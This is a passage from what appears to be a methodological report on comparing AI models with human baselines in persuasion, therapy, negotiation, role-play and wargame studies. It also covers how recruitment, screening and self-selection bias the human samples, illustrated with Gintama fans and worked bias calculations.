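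This does not show that crisis training is useless. The researchers kept the best five of ten laypeople, judged on the same replies that the raters would read, but used all five volunteers. This selection may have helped the laypeople as much as training helped the volunteers. The volunteers had also trained for telephone calls, where they could comfort someone with a calm voice or a well-timed silence, which they could not do in writing. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that time pressure and compassion fatigue may hold crisis workers back, but the change of medium seems a likelier explanation because the volunteers were writing ten replies for a study, not answering calls on a shift.

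Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) gave the human side more help in *When ELIZA meets therapists*. They recruited a convenience sample of 13 therapists, meaning those who were easy to reach. The therapists had between five and more than 20 years of experience and knew they were competing with ChatGPT. Each had a month to answer nine of the 18 couple therapy scenarios. Their colleagues then voted on the six or seven replies to each scenario, and only the winning reply went into the comparison. The research team chose ChatGPT's best replies in a similar way.

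A panel of 830 Americans rated the replies on five questions covering qualities such as empathy and cultural sensitivity. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 points out of 35 and the therapists 26.1. Hatch and colleagues call the difference large. It is statistically reliable, but it amounts to about a third of a point per question on a seven-point scale, and ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long. Panel members could barely tell who had written which replies, yet they scored replies 5.7 points higher when they thought a therapist had written them. Some of them may have assumed that any good reply came from a therapist.

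The best of six or seven replies is a harder standard than a typical therapist's reply, so the human baseline was strong in that respect. But it covered only writing one message to an imaginary couple, which is a small part of a therapist's work. Four of the 13 also had no background in couple therapy. The analysis pools them with the nine who did, so it does not show whether specialists alone would have beaten ChatGPT.

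*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared political messages by GPT-4, playing a partisan Democrat or Republican, with messages of similar length on the same issues by eight American political consultants. The 4,955 participants each read messages on vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportations. When GPT-4 played a member of the reader's own party, it was more persuasive than the consultants on all three right-leaning positions, by 4.9 to 6.7 points out of 100. On the three left-leaning positions, there was no significant difference. Overall, GPT-4 was no more persuasive with a partisan role than without one, so role-play does not explain its success.

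All eight consultants were Democrats, since the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. GPT-4 only matched the consultants on left-leaning messages but beat them on right-leaning ones, where they set a lower baseline. They may have been worse at arguing against their own side. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, which gives no sign that they tried less hard, though length is a crude measure of effort. Republican consultants might have matched GPT-4 on the right-leaning messages. The researchers add that consultants may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences, and that they often work in teams over weeks.

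### Canvassers and debate champions

The persuasion experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran from October 2025 to May 2026 tested large samples of people at several skill levels on the same task, which none of the studies above did. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the results are far more current than those for GPT-4.

| Human persuaders | How they qualified | Shift in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
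|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Representative sample of UK crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Work for a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Success in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-final or better at a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | The same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

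The leads in the first four rows come from a pooled analysis of three experiments. The lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, and the comparable lead before coaching was 6.0. During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Their own persuasiveness improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

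AI therefore won at every level of human skill, though the size of its lead varied. A comparison with random crowd workers alone would have shown a gap of 8.2 points, nearly twice the gap with elite debaters. Even the best individual, a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, fell 4 points short of the AI average. The order of the three middle groups means little because their results overlap within statistical uncertainty.

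The groups differed in preparation and rewards as well as skill. Random laypeople had no time to prepare and could win a bonus of only £10. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research, a vote on which issues everyone would argue, and a chance at £1,000. Part of the debaters' advantage may come from preparation and motivation, which the experiment cannot separate from ability. To isolate expertise, an evaluator would have to give every group the same preparation time and rewards.

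Eighteen of the canvassers also tried to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, they raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The cause suited the canvassers well, since their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, but having to type may have put them at a disadvantage because canvassers usually talk to people. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The "expert humans" in their title are debaters and canvassers, and we can only guess whether the results extend to other professions.

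Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced its lead as much as any change of human opponent. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Replacing random crowd workers with elite debaters had narrowed the lead by 3.6 points.

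## Recruiting and screening enthusiasts, and how self-selection biases the sample

An evaluator who wants *Gintama* fans as the baseline can't draw twenty at random, because nobody keeps a list of them all. Evaluators usually post an invitation where fans gather, then choose among those who answer. The place, the wording of the invitation and the screening test all affect how good the players are, and therefore how hard they are for a model to beat.

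### Where to find fans

| Channel | Whom it reaches most easily | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fan groups on Discord, QQ or forums | People who post often and enjoy discussing the work | People who watch alone or read without posting |
| Conventions and themed shops | People who dress up, perform or collect | People who live far away or can't afford the trip |
| Game and role-play servers | Practised players and their friends | Beginners, lapsed players and fans who have never role-played |
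| Social media | Followers of the accounts that share the invitation | Users of other platforms |
| Referrals from participants | Friends of the first recruits | Anyone outside their circles |

Recruiting through two channels, as Qiu and colleagues did with online groups and a Shanghai mall, widens the sample but may not balance it. *Demographics and Health Behavior of Video Game and eSports Players in Germany* recruited people at esports events, which probably over-represented fans of the games on show. To reduce this bias, the researchers also posted the survey on various gaming websites and forums. About half of the sample still played *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a larger share than the game has among players overall.

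The reward also affects who takes part. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) surveyed fans of Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams live video, and recruited them through Discord, QQ, public social media and personal contacts. The survey offered a reward chosen to appeal mainly to people who already knew the streamer, and it collected 334 valid responses. Such a reward discourages people who only want the money, but it probably also attracts the most devoted fans more than casual ones.

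### Counting people at each stage

Evaluators usually cannot tell how many people saw an open invitation. For *Laxer Clinical Criteria for Gaming Disorder May Hinder Future Efforts*, researchers advertised a survey on three Polish gaming forums with about 970,000, 50,000 and 25,000 registered members, and on the forums' social media pages. They gave no response rate because they could not tell how many players saw the link. Qiu and colleagues report 300 valid questionnaires but not how many fans received one.

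Evaluators can give each recruitment channel its own link and record the group's membership on the day of posting, the number of views if the platform shows it, and how many people applied, passed each screening step, started the task and finished it. Suppose 800 people view a post, 60 apply, 15 pass the screening and 12 finish. Reporting only that 12 of 15 finished would leave out that those 12 were 1.5 per cent of the people who saw the post. People also drop out for different reasons at different stages. Someone who ignores the post may be busy, while someone who quits after 40 replies may have found the task tedious or hard.

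*Human participants in AI research* (2023), a set of guidelines, calls on researchers to report the recruitment source and sampling method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also covers any feature of recruitment likely to bias the sample. "We recruited anime enthusiasts online" is too vague to satisfy either.

### Writing a screening test

The simplest test is to ask applicants how well they know the character. This quickly removes honest people who have never seen the series, but it can't detect exaggeration or misunderstanding. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) examines the same problem in surveys of programmers. In an earlier survey, only 33 of the 129 people from a commercial panel who claimed programming skill could say what a few lines of simple code would print. In a batch from another platform, 42 per cent of self-declared programmers failed the researchers' criteria.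 Not all of them were lying, since someone who writes spreadsheet formulas may sincerely believe that this is programming, just as someone who has seen forty clips of Gintoki may sincerely believe they know him well.

A knowledge quiz is harder to fake. Danilova and colleagues wanted questions that real programmers could answer quickly and others could neither guess nor look up in time. One question asked which lesser-known programming languages people had used, and all but one of the languages were fake. An anime version could list six minor characters, five of them invented, and ask which one the applicant likes best, with a "none of these" option. The researchers also tested their questions on people whose skill they already knew, including students and professional programmers. They then offered non-programmers extra money for correct answers, however they got them. An evaluator can do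 the same on a small scale by giving a draft quiz to five known fans and five non-fans who can use a search engine and a chatbot.

Quizzes also reject people who belong in the study. In *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) reread all the answers from 86 people they had excluded from a survey of 1,048 programmers for failing a coding or attention question. At least two of the three researchers judged 74 of the 86 to be genuine. Nobody could check who the respondents were, but this judgement fits the finding by Danilova and colleagues that 6 per cent of real programmers fail the question that excluded most of these people. That question used a style of code that some Python and database programmers never see. A devoted reader of the *Gintama* manga would similarly fail a quiz about the anime's voice actors. If the target population is ordinary fans,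 a hard quiz also wrongly removes the less knowledgeable ones.

Chatbots have weakened quizzes further. In 2025, Ryan and colleagues gave five free chatbots the six questions that Danilova and colleagues had recommended. All five chatbots answered five of the questions correctly, and three also answered the sixth. In *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts*, Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) report that ChatGPT can now get past the static visual questions that once stopped it. They tested video and audio questions that reveal the key information step by step under a strict time limit.

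The evaluator needs an audition to tell whether someone can play the part, because familiarity and quiz scores don't show this. Each applicant plays two or three short scenes, which raters score blind. The scenes should resemble those in the main study but not appear in it. An audition reveals stiff writing, but it misses gaps in knowledge that the scenes don't touch, and it can't show whether someone will still write well at the hundredth reply.

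An applicant who secretly uses a chatbot is a greater danger in an audition than in a quiz, because a model may have written part of the "human" baseline. Detection software is a weak defence. Ryan and colleagues had Claude write a technical answer, which ChatGPT classified as possibly AI or possibly human. After Claude rewrote it to be "super casual and human-sounding", ChatGPT classified it as probably human. Of the screening methods they reviewed, only video interviews seemed to stop human fraud, chatbots and automated responses alike. They consider interviews impractical for a large anonymous survey, but an evaluator who needs twenty writers can hold the auditions on video calls.

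The three tests work best in order of effort: a question about familiarity for everyone, a short and easy quiz for those who claim to know the character, and a live audition for those who pass. But if the evaluator keeps only the best auditions, the baseline will represent only fans who did well in an audition. Their audition scores will also overstate their ability, because some of them were lucky that day, so the baseline has to come from new scenes.

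Payment makes screening harder. Ryan and colleagues describe a health survey that received 73 responses in seven months. After the researchers offered a $5 gift card, they received 2,440 more in three days and discarded all of them. Ryan and colleagues conclude that paid surveys should go only to known people and that openly advertised surveys should be unpaid. Few fans would write 120 replies without pay, but an evaluator can leave the short application form unpaid and offer money only to people who have appeared on a call.

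### How self-selection changes the average

Even an honest and well-screened group of volunteers can differ from the population. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives a formula for the size of the error. Each person has some skill and some probability of joining. Across the population, the expected result is approximately:

sample mean − population mean = covariance of joining probability and skill ÷ average joining probability

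The covariance is the average across people of joining probability times skill, minus the average joining probability times the average skill. It is positive if more skilled people tend to be more likely to join, negative if they tend to be less likely, and zero if joining probability has no linear relationship with skill.

Suppose a series has 10,000 fans. Ninety per cent have a role-playing skill of 3.0 and a 1 per cent chance of joining the study. The other ten per cent have a skill of 4.0, spend more time in fan groups, and have a 10 per cent chance of joining.

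| | Ordinary fans | Skilled fans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the population | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Skill | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.10 on average |
| Probability of joining | 1% | 10% | 1.9% on average |
| Expected volunteers | 90 | 100 | 190 |

The volunteers' average skill is (90 × 3.0 + 100 × 4.0) ÷ 190, or 3.53, which is 0.43 above the true average of 3.10. The formula gives the same bias. The average of joining probability times skill is 0.0670, and the product of the separate averages is 0.019 × 3.10, or 0.0589. The covariance is the difference, 0.0081, and dividing it by the average joining probability, 0.019, gives 0.43.

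A model that scores 3.3 on the same scale would rank below these volunteers, even though it plays the part better than nine in ten fans.

Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. If the evaluator reaches 100,000 similar fans, about 1,900 will volunteer, and their average will still be 3.53. A low response rate doesn't by itself cause bias. If both groups became half as likely to join, the covariance and the average probability would both halve, so the bias would stay the same. But a low response rate makes a large bias possible. Bethlehem compares a Dutch web survey that 170,000 people chose to complete with ordinary official surveys that draw people at random and get answers from about 70 per cent. In the worst case, the web survey's error would be 13 times as large as that of the official surveys.

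Scores can be stable even when the sample is unrepresentative. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether models that play a persona stay consistent under questioning, took its human baseline from 63 people. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit further participants, and stopped after five waves because the scores had settled. They acknowledge that the sample still leaned towards Korean nationals. The scores had settled on the average for people this method reaches, which may differ from the average for other people.

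### When the volunteers are worse than average

Self-selection can also bias the baseline downward. Suppose the most skilled fans earn more from writing commissioned stories or running paid game sessions than the study pays. If 0.5 per cent of them join, along with 2 per cent of ordinary fans, the sample will contain about 180 ordinary fans and 5 skilled ones, with an average score of 3.03. A model that scores 3.07 would beat this baseline despite being worse than the average fan. Because ordinary fans make up nine tenths of this population, the downward bias can't exceed 0.10, while the upward bias could reach 0.90.

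Screening can have the same effect. Suppose all fans are equally likely to apply, so that 90 ordinary and 10 skilled fans do. Of these, 54 ordinary fans but only 2 skilled ones pass a quiz on birthdays and episode numbers, because the skilled fans care more about how the characters talk. The average falls from 3.10 to 3.04. The quiz would leave the average unchanged if both groups passed at the same rate, so an evaluator should check in a pilot whether quiz scores rise or fall with audition scores.

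Self-selection can also keep enthusiasts out of a sample, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found when it measured how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers. Participants had to do a random half of their tasks without AI, and more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work that way. METR thinks that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed. The study therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI, and METR believes its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low.

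Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Role-players who choose their own scenarios could similarly skip the ones they would play badly, which would make the human players look better than they are. Assigning the scenarios avoids this.

### Evidence on who volunteers

The best direct test of self-selection among enthusiasts comes from the online game *World of Warcraft*. *Does Self-Selection Affect Samples' Representativeness in Online Surveys?* (Khazaal, van Singer and colleagues, 2014) compared 762 characters whose players had answered advertisements, mostly on gaming forums, for two earlier surveys with 478 characters drawn at random from French-language servers. The game publishes every character's achievements, so nobody in the random sample could refuse to take part. All the characters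 had reached the game's highest level, so the comparison left out beginners.

The volunteers' characters scored higher than those in the random sample on eight of ten measures. They had completed 49 per cent of the game's quests on average, compared with 26 per cent in the random sample, and 40 per cent of the achievements for group missions, compared with 28 per cent. The two samples did not differ in exploration or in membership of guilds (player associations).

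Guilds affected recruitment. No guild had more than two characters in the random sample, but 26 guilds had between three and eleven among the volunteers. These guilds supplied about a quarter of the volunteers who belonged to a guild, probably because members encouraged one another to take part in the study. An evaluator who recruits through a role-play server could likewise end up with six players who learned the same habits from one another.

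This is strong evidence that involved players are more likely to volunteer, though the size of the gap is less certain. Many people have several characters, and volunteers may have named their best one, while a random draw could pick a neglected one. Achievements reflect time spent as well as ability, so someone who has finished every quest isn't necessarily good at speaking in character.

The psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow studied research volunteers from the 1960s onwards. According to a textbook chapter, *5.4 Practical Considerations*, they found that volunteers are on average more interested in the topic, more educated, more intelligent, more sociable and of higher social class than other people, and have a greater need for approval. Most of these traits would probably help someone write comforting replies as Gintoki, so self-selection is likely to raise the human scores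 in most role-play studies.

However, the pattern depends on the study. *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies* reports that healthy volunteers in early drug trials tend to be less neurotic than the general population. In Poland, Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, found more psychological problems among volunteers for paid studies than among people who had never applied to one, and the number varied with the advertisement. Volunteers reported an average of 26 symptoms of personality disorders when the advertisement was about ordinary life events, 31 when it was about a recent crisis, and 40 when it was about a crisis that had led to low mood. The comparison group reported 20. The third advertisement asked for people in low mood, so some difference was to be expected, and the groups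 had only 32 to 100 people each.

Kaźmierczak and colleagues also describe a later experiment about the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students had played guards and prisoners. In the later experiment, researchers invited students either to "a psychological study of prison life" or simply to a psychological study. Those who responded to the mention of prison were more aggressive, authoritarian and narcissistic. Similarly, "Can you beat an AI at playing Gintoki?" and "Help a stranger through a bad day as Gintoki" would probably attract different fans to a role-play evaluation, and the second group may well be better at comforting people. If evaluators publish the exact wording of their invitation, readers can judge its likely effect.

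### DeepSeek's request on Xiaohongshu

In spring 2026, DeepSeek researcher Deli Chen published role-play instructions for the company's V4 model and asked hundreds of role-players on the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu for feedback on how well DeepSeek's models play characters. ChinaTalk's *Chinese Labs' Latest Product?* reports this but does not give the number who replied.

This is a sensible way to recruit people for finding faults. If one user notices that a character forgets her own brother after fifty messages, the fault is real however unusual the user is. The same replies could not support a claim such as "most role-players prefer V4", because Xiaohongshu reaches only some role-players. ChinaTalk interviewed ten enthusiasts, researchers and journalists. One of them, an experienced role-player, said that teenagers favour the mobile apps of large companies, adults go to less moderated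 websites, and the most technical users gather around SillyTavern, a program for role-playing with a model of one's choice. She called this group "completely separated" from the rest. One of SillyTavern's developers knew of two Chinese communities with more than 100,000 members each.

The direction of the bias is hard to guess. The Chinese role-players whom ChinaTalk interviewed overwhelmingly preferred American models, and dedicated users tend to switch to them. Those who had left DeepSeek may have ignored the request, which would make the feedback too favorable, or they may have been eager to complain. The people who answered would also need to audition before serving as a human baseline, since they had shown only that they could use the model.

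### What weighting, quotas and a second channel can repair

Weighting gives more influence to people from groups that the sample under-represents. In the example of the 10,000 fans, suppose the evaluator knows that 10 per cent of all fans are skilled and can tell which volunteers are. Counting the ordinary fans' average as 90 per cent of the result and the skilled fans' as 10 per cent gives exactly 3.10, because skill does not vary within either group. Weighting by age or gender is easier, since the population figures may be available, but the average would stay at 3.53 if skilled fans had the same mix of ages and genders as the rest.

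Weighting did not remove the errors in polls from self-selected web panels for the Dutch election of 2006. Bethlehem compares three such polls, all weighted, with a survey that drew people at random from the population register and interviewed them in person. The web polls missed each party's result by 1.3 to 2.0 seats on average, and the random survey missed by 0.4. The interview method also differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

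When the population figures are unknown, researchers can estimate them with a smaller random survey, called a reference survey. Bethlehem notes that the weighted result is only about as precise as that small survey, however many volunteers there are. For anime fans, the evaluator would also need a random sample of the general public large enough to include a useful number of them.

Weighting participants to match the population does little for a baseline of twenty writers. If two of them represent most of the population, the result depends mostly on how well those two wrote. Weighting also can't account for groups from which nobody joined. If a different fan plays each character, weighting the fans also changes how much each character counts.

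The evaluator can set quotas before collecting data. They might reserve ten of the twenty places for people who have never role-played, or accept no more than two people from any one server, which would limit the guild effect. But people still choose whether to apply within each quota, so the ten newcomers may be more confident than most newcomers. The evaluator would also need outside information to know whether newcomers should make up half the sample.

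Recruiting through a second channel is most useful as a check. If fans from a convention score 3.2 in the auditions and fans from Discord score 3.6, the choice of channel matters, and the evaluator should report both figures. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the sample is unbiased, because both channels may attract the same kind of person. The two groups of *World of Warcraft* volunteers had signed up a year or more apart and differed on only three of the ten measures, but both were well above the random sample on most of the ten. A researcher with only the two volunteer groups would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

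The second channel should therefore use a different method, such as random invitation. Khazaal and colleagues suggest working with a website's operators to email a random selection of its users. Similarly, a server's moderators could invite fifty people chosen at random from the membership list. Some would decline, but the evaluator would know how many were invited and could compare those who accepted with the volunteers from the open call.

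## Choosing the format: single replies, long conversations or whole games

After recruiting the players, the evaluator has to choose a format. A fan can write a single reply as Gintoki, stay in character through a long conversation, or play him in a game with other players. These formats require different skills, and a model that does well in one may do badly in another. In the two rounds of the anime-fan study, for example, a model had little time to repeat itself and the user had little chance to push back.

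### Conversations with a private goal

If a character wants something, an evaluator can score what the player achieved as well as how the player sounded. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) had people and language models play characters with private goals. In one scene, a phone is on sale for $650. The buyer hopes to pay $454 and the seller hopes to get $610. The players have up to 20 turns to speak, gesture, act or walk away. A judge then scores how far each player achieved their goal, from 0 to 10, along with six other qualities, such as believability.

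GPT-4 was the best of the four models in the study, so Zhou and colleagues compared it with people on 20 tasks. They collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people. The participants didn't know whether their partner was human. GPT-4 and human raters each scored the conversations.

| Player | Partner | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
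| GPT-4 | Person | 4.85 | 5.25 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 |
| Person | Person | 6.15 | 6.05 |

People scored higher in every comparison, although the difference between the human raters' scores for people (6.05) and for GPT-4 (5.25) was not significant. People also used far fewer words per turn, 16.8 against GPT-4's 45.5.

The phone sale shows one reason. As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened at its own target of $454, so any compromise left it paying more than it wanted. A person in the same role opened at $400 and pointed out that a private sale came without a warranty. GPT-4 also tended to restate what its partner had said before answering, which may make a single reply seem attentive but doesn't lower the price.

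The believability scores did not reflect any of this. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave itself 9.25 and people 9.10 to 9.15. An evaluator who scored only how natural and in character the players were would have found no difference between them.

The choice of tasks also favoured the people. Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 tasks from a pool of 450 because they were hard for GPT-4. For each task they estimated the best score that any model might plausibly get and the worst that GPT-4 might get, then kept the tasks with the largest gaps. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 across the whole pool with other models as partners, but the study has no human scores for that pool.

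A person and a model can be equally good overall but do badly on different tasks. If the evaluator keeps only the fifth of the tasks on which the model does worst, the person will win easily. The SOTOPIA result is therefore good evidence that people beat GPT-4 where GPT-4 was weak, which is useful to a developer looking for faults, but it can't show that people were better in general. The anime-fan study was biased toward the models, because its researchers had chosen them for doing well on its scenarios.

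It is also unclear which people beat GPT-4. In the appendix on human performance, Zhou and colleagues show the chat interface and call the players "human annotators", but they do not report how many players there were, how they recruited them, or whether the players had any experience of acting or bargaining. They document the raters much better, reporting that 43 of 235 crowd workers passed a paid qualification test. The players may have been crowd workers too, or the researchers' colleagues.

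Newer models score higher on the same 20 tasks. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.97 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 5.90 as released and 7.65 after the researchers trained it for this kind of conversation. Both 6.97 and 7.65 are above the human scores from 2023, but they do not show that models have overtaken people, because no people played and GPT-4o was both the partner and the judge. GPT-4o may concede more easily than a person or score more generously than GPT-4 did. Either would help explain why even the small model, before this training, scored a point higher than GPT-4 had against people. To settle the question, an evaluator would need new human players with the same partner and judge.

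### A long dialogue built on a human script

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt used a much longer exchange from a company's negotiation-training software. A trainee plays a customer renewing a contract, choosing among prepared lines, and a scripted supplier answers. The researchers followed the sequence of choices that the designers considered best. At 23 points, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that they had trained on 90 similar scenarios wrote an alternative to the supplier's scripted line.

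Each of the 38 raters saw about half of the dialogue, because a pilot had suggested that 23 pairs in one sitting would tire people. At each point they chose the line that fitted the conversation better, and afterwards they rated the lines on six qualities. The model's line was the minority choice at 20 of the 23 points, and its share of the votes ranged from 5 to 68 per cent.

Lu and colleagues report that average ratings for overall quality did not differ significantly, but that the model's lines got worse over the dialogue while the human lines got better. Their estimates support a somewhat different account. What they call an average difference is the estimated difference at the start of the dialogue, where the model leads by a negligible 0.008 points on a scale from 1 to 5. With each turn, the human lines gain 0.027 points and the model falls 0.029 points further behind, so the model's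 own ratings drop by only 0.002 points per turn.

| Overall quality, as estimated | Human lines | Model's lines |
|---|---|---|
| Change per turn | +0.027 | −0.002 |
| Change from turn 1 to turn 23 | +0.59 | −0.04 |
| Model's deficit at turn 12 | | 0.34 |
| Model's deficit at turn 23 | | 0.66 |

The model's lines stayed about the same in quality while the human lines improved, and over the whole dialogue the human lines were about a third of a point better. The raters' direct choices showed no significant trend over the turns, which further weakens the evidence for a growing gap.

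The design probably favoured the human script. The customer's lines were written as replies to the scripted supplier and stayed the same whatever the model wrote. At turn 12, the scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks, while the model refuses to give discounts. In both versions the customer then expresses appreciation for the suggestion, although the model made none. Only 5 per cent of raters chose the model's line at that point. They may not have seen the customer's answer when they chose, but they had gone through the dialogue before they gave their ratings. Such mismatches can also accumulate, which would help the human lines more towards the end.

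The instructions partly made up for this by showing the model the customer's next line, so it could write towards it. But they also made the problem worse by telling the model to be as brief as possible and use no more than one sentence. The model sometimes broke that limit, but the scripted supplier often used two or three sentences. Ratings of how interesting a line was were the most closely related to ratings of its overall quality, and a very short line has less room to be interesting.

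Because the customer ignored what the model wrote, this was closer to 23 single replies in a long context than to a long conversation. The model never had to deal with the consequences of refusing a discount, for example. Lu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge three more scenarios of over 30 turns each, and it again preferred the human lines. Those scenarios also followed human scripts, so they have the same limitation.

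An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the human and the model the same opening and the same partner, then letting each conversation take its own course, but later turns are then no longer directly comparable. To compare late turns too, the evaluator could stop several conversations halfway, some played by people and some by models, and have new players of both kinds continue each one.

Other evidence does suggest that models get worse in long play. The University of California San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* describes how a team led by the university had models fight battles in the tabletop game Dungeons and Dragons. IFLScience's *Scientists Forced AI Language Models To Play Dungeons & Dragons* quotes the team's paper, which reports that all the models showed "progressive degradation in long-horizon scenarios". A test of single replies would have missed this decline.

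### When doing better differs from being more human

*To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) shows that a model can resemble people less because it does better than they do. In the experiment, 748 people in groups elected leaders, and the researchers varied how much members could see of one another's demographic details. Groups simulated by Claude chose leaders more on merit than the human groups did, while groups simulated by Gemini and GPT behaved more like the human ones. A company that wants a good leader might prefer Claude's choice, but a psychologist studying prejudice would learn more from a model that reproduced human prejudice.

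A game's rules or scenario determine whether an evaluator can measure how well the players do, or only how closely models resemble people. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) used a number game with a clear target, so groups could do better or worse. Human groups settled down and improved, while groups of models kept changing their guesses. Some people kept the same guess throughout a game, which no model did. These differences in behaviour help to explain the difference in performance.

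The party game Werewolf also has winners, but its results are harder to attribute to one player. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), one person joined a group of models in each game. The good team won 7 of 10 games when the person was on it, and the werewolves won 8 of 10 when the person was a werewolf. These wins may have been mostly due to the models on the same team. Ten games are also very few, so seven wins are compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent.

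### A wargame without a best move

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) studied a game that nobody can win. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academia and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams recommended when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

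The teams could combine any of 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games, each writing the whole discussion for a six-person team. The researchers compared how often human and simulated teams chose each action and found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action, including doing nothing, is the best choice, so these numbers don't show that the oldest model played best. The president's priorities are to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Holding fire may help avoid escalation but endanger service members. The game also never shows which policy would have worked, because a team's choices in the first move don't affect the second.

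A model that holds fire more often than the experts may have avoided a needless war, or it may have left a crew to die. Researchers cannot tell which from the game or from the experts' choices, which show only what such people tend to do. A critique in War on the Rocks (2026) makes a similar point about nuclear simulations, arguing that a wargame is a way to study how people think under strategic conditions and that it is a mistake to treat it as a search for the best strategy.

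The number of matching actions is a crude measure even of resemblance, because a match means only that the researchers did not detect a difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, they could easily miss a gap of up to about 18 percentage points on an action that half the teams choose.

The models also rank differently when the measure is how much the second move depends on the first. Human teams that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive again 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had first tried to calm the situation, a gap of 29 points. The gap was 26 points for GPT-4, 14 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-3.5. Although GPT-3.5 chose individual actions about as often as people did, its second move depended much less on its first than theirs did.

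The models matched human teams less closely in their discussions than in their decisions. Simulated team members rarely disagreed, a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. Longer discussions made the simulated teams more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, but also made all three models choose more actions than people did. The researchers chose the discussion length for the main comparison after seeing these results, so the comparison may slightly overstate how closely the models match people.

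Newer models have replaced all three, and researchers have since varied the format. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options as human participants in crisis simulations with several rounds, then compares how often their choices agree and how severe those choices are. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played against an AI adversary in a fictional Arctic crisis. According to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the exercise was meant to test whether the AI could credibly act as a state, and it did not evaluate the attachés' decisions. Sensibly, neither study measures who played better.

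The scenario can matter as much as the players. In League and Dawson's wargame (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026), two nuclear states played by AI avoided war. This surprised League and Dawson, who had expected escalation based on earlier simulations, including Kenneth Payne's work on nuclear crises. One crisis is therefore too little evidence that a model is more warlike than people. Matlin (*Position*, 2026) argues that open-ended wargames are best used as stress tests, which can expose a model's failures but can't prove that it is safe to rely on. This seems right, since an alarming decision is informative even if nobody can say what the best one would have been.

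### Dungeons and Dragons, and groups that agree too much

In Dungeons and Dragons, players speak and act as characters in a story that a game master leads. *Personas in Groups* (2025) took its human baseline from 985 games. The researchers had models replay seven of them with the same characters, opening scenario and order of turns. The games had five to seven players and lasted between 69 and 502 turns. After the opening, the models made up their own story, so their lines did not have to fit a human script.

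The researchers measured creativity and group cohesion from the text. The models' games were less creative and more cohesive than the human ones, and simple instructions about each player's persona did not make them match. The human games served here as a sample of behaviour, so a less creative game was not necessarily a worse one. High cohesion could mean that the group worked well together, or that no player ever acted against the group. To find out which games were better, the researchers would have needed to ask players or readers which they enjoyed.

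The researchers call the work preliminary, and the imbalance between the two sides is a good reason to do so. Every turn in a game depends on the ones before it, so a game with 502 turns does not provide 502 separate pieces of evidence, and the models' side of the comparison amounts to seven games.

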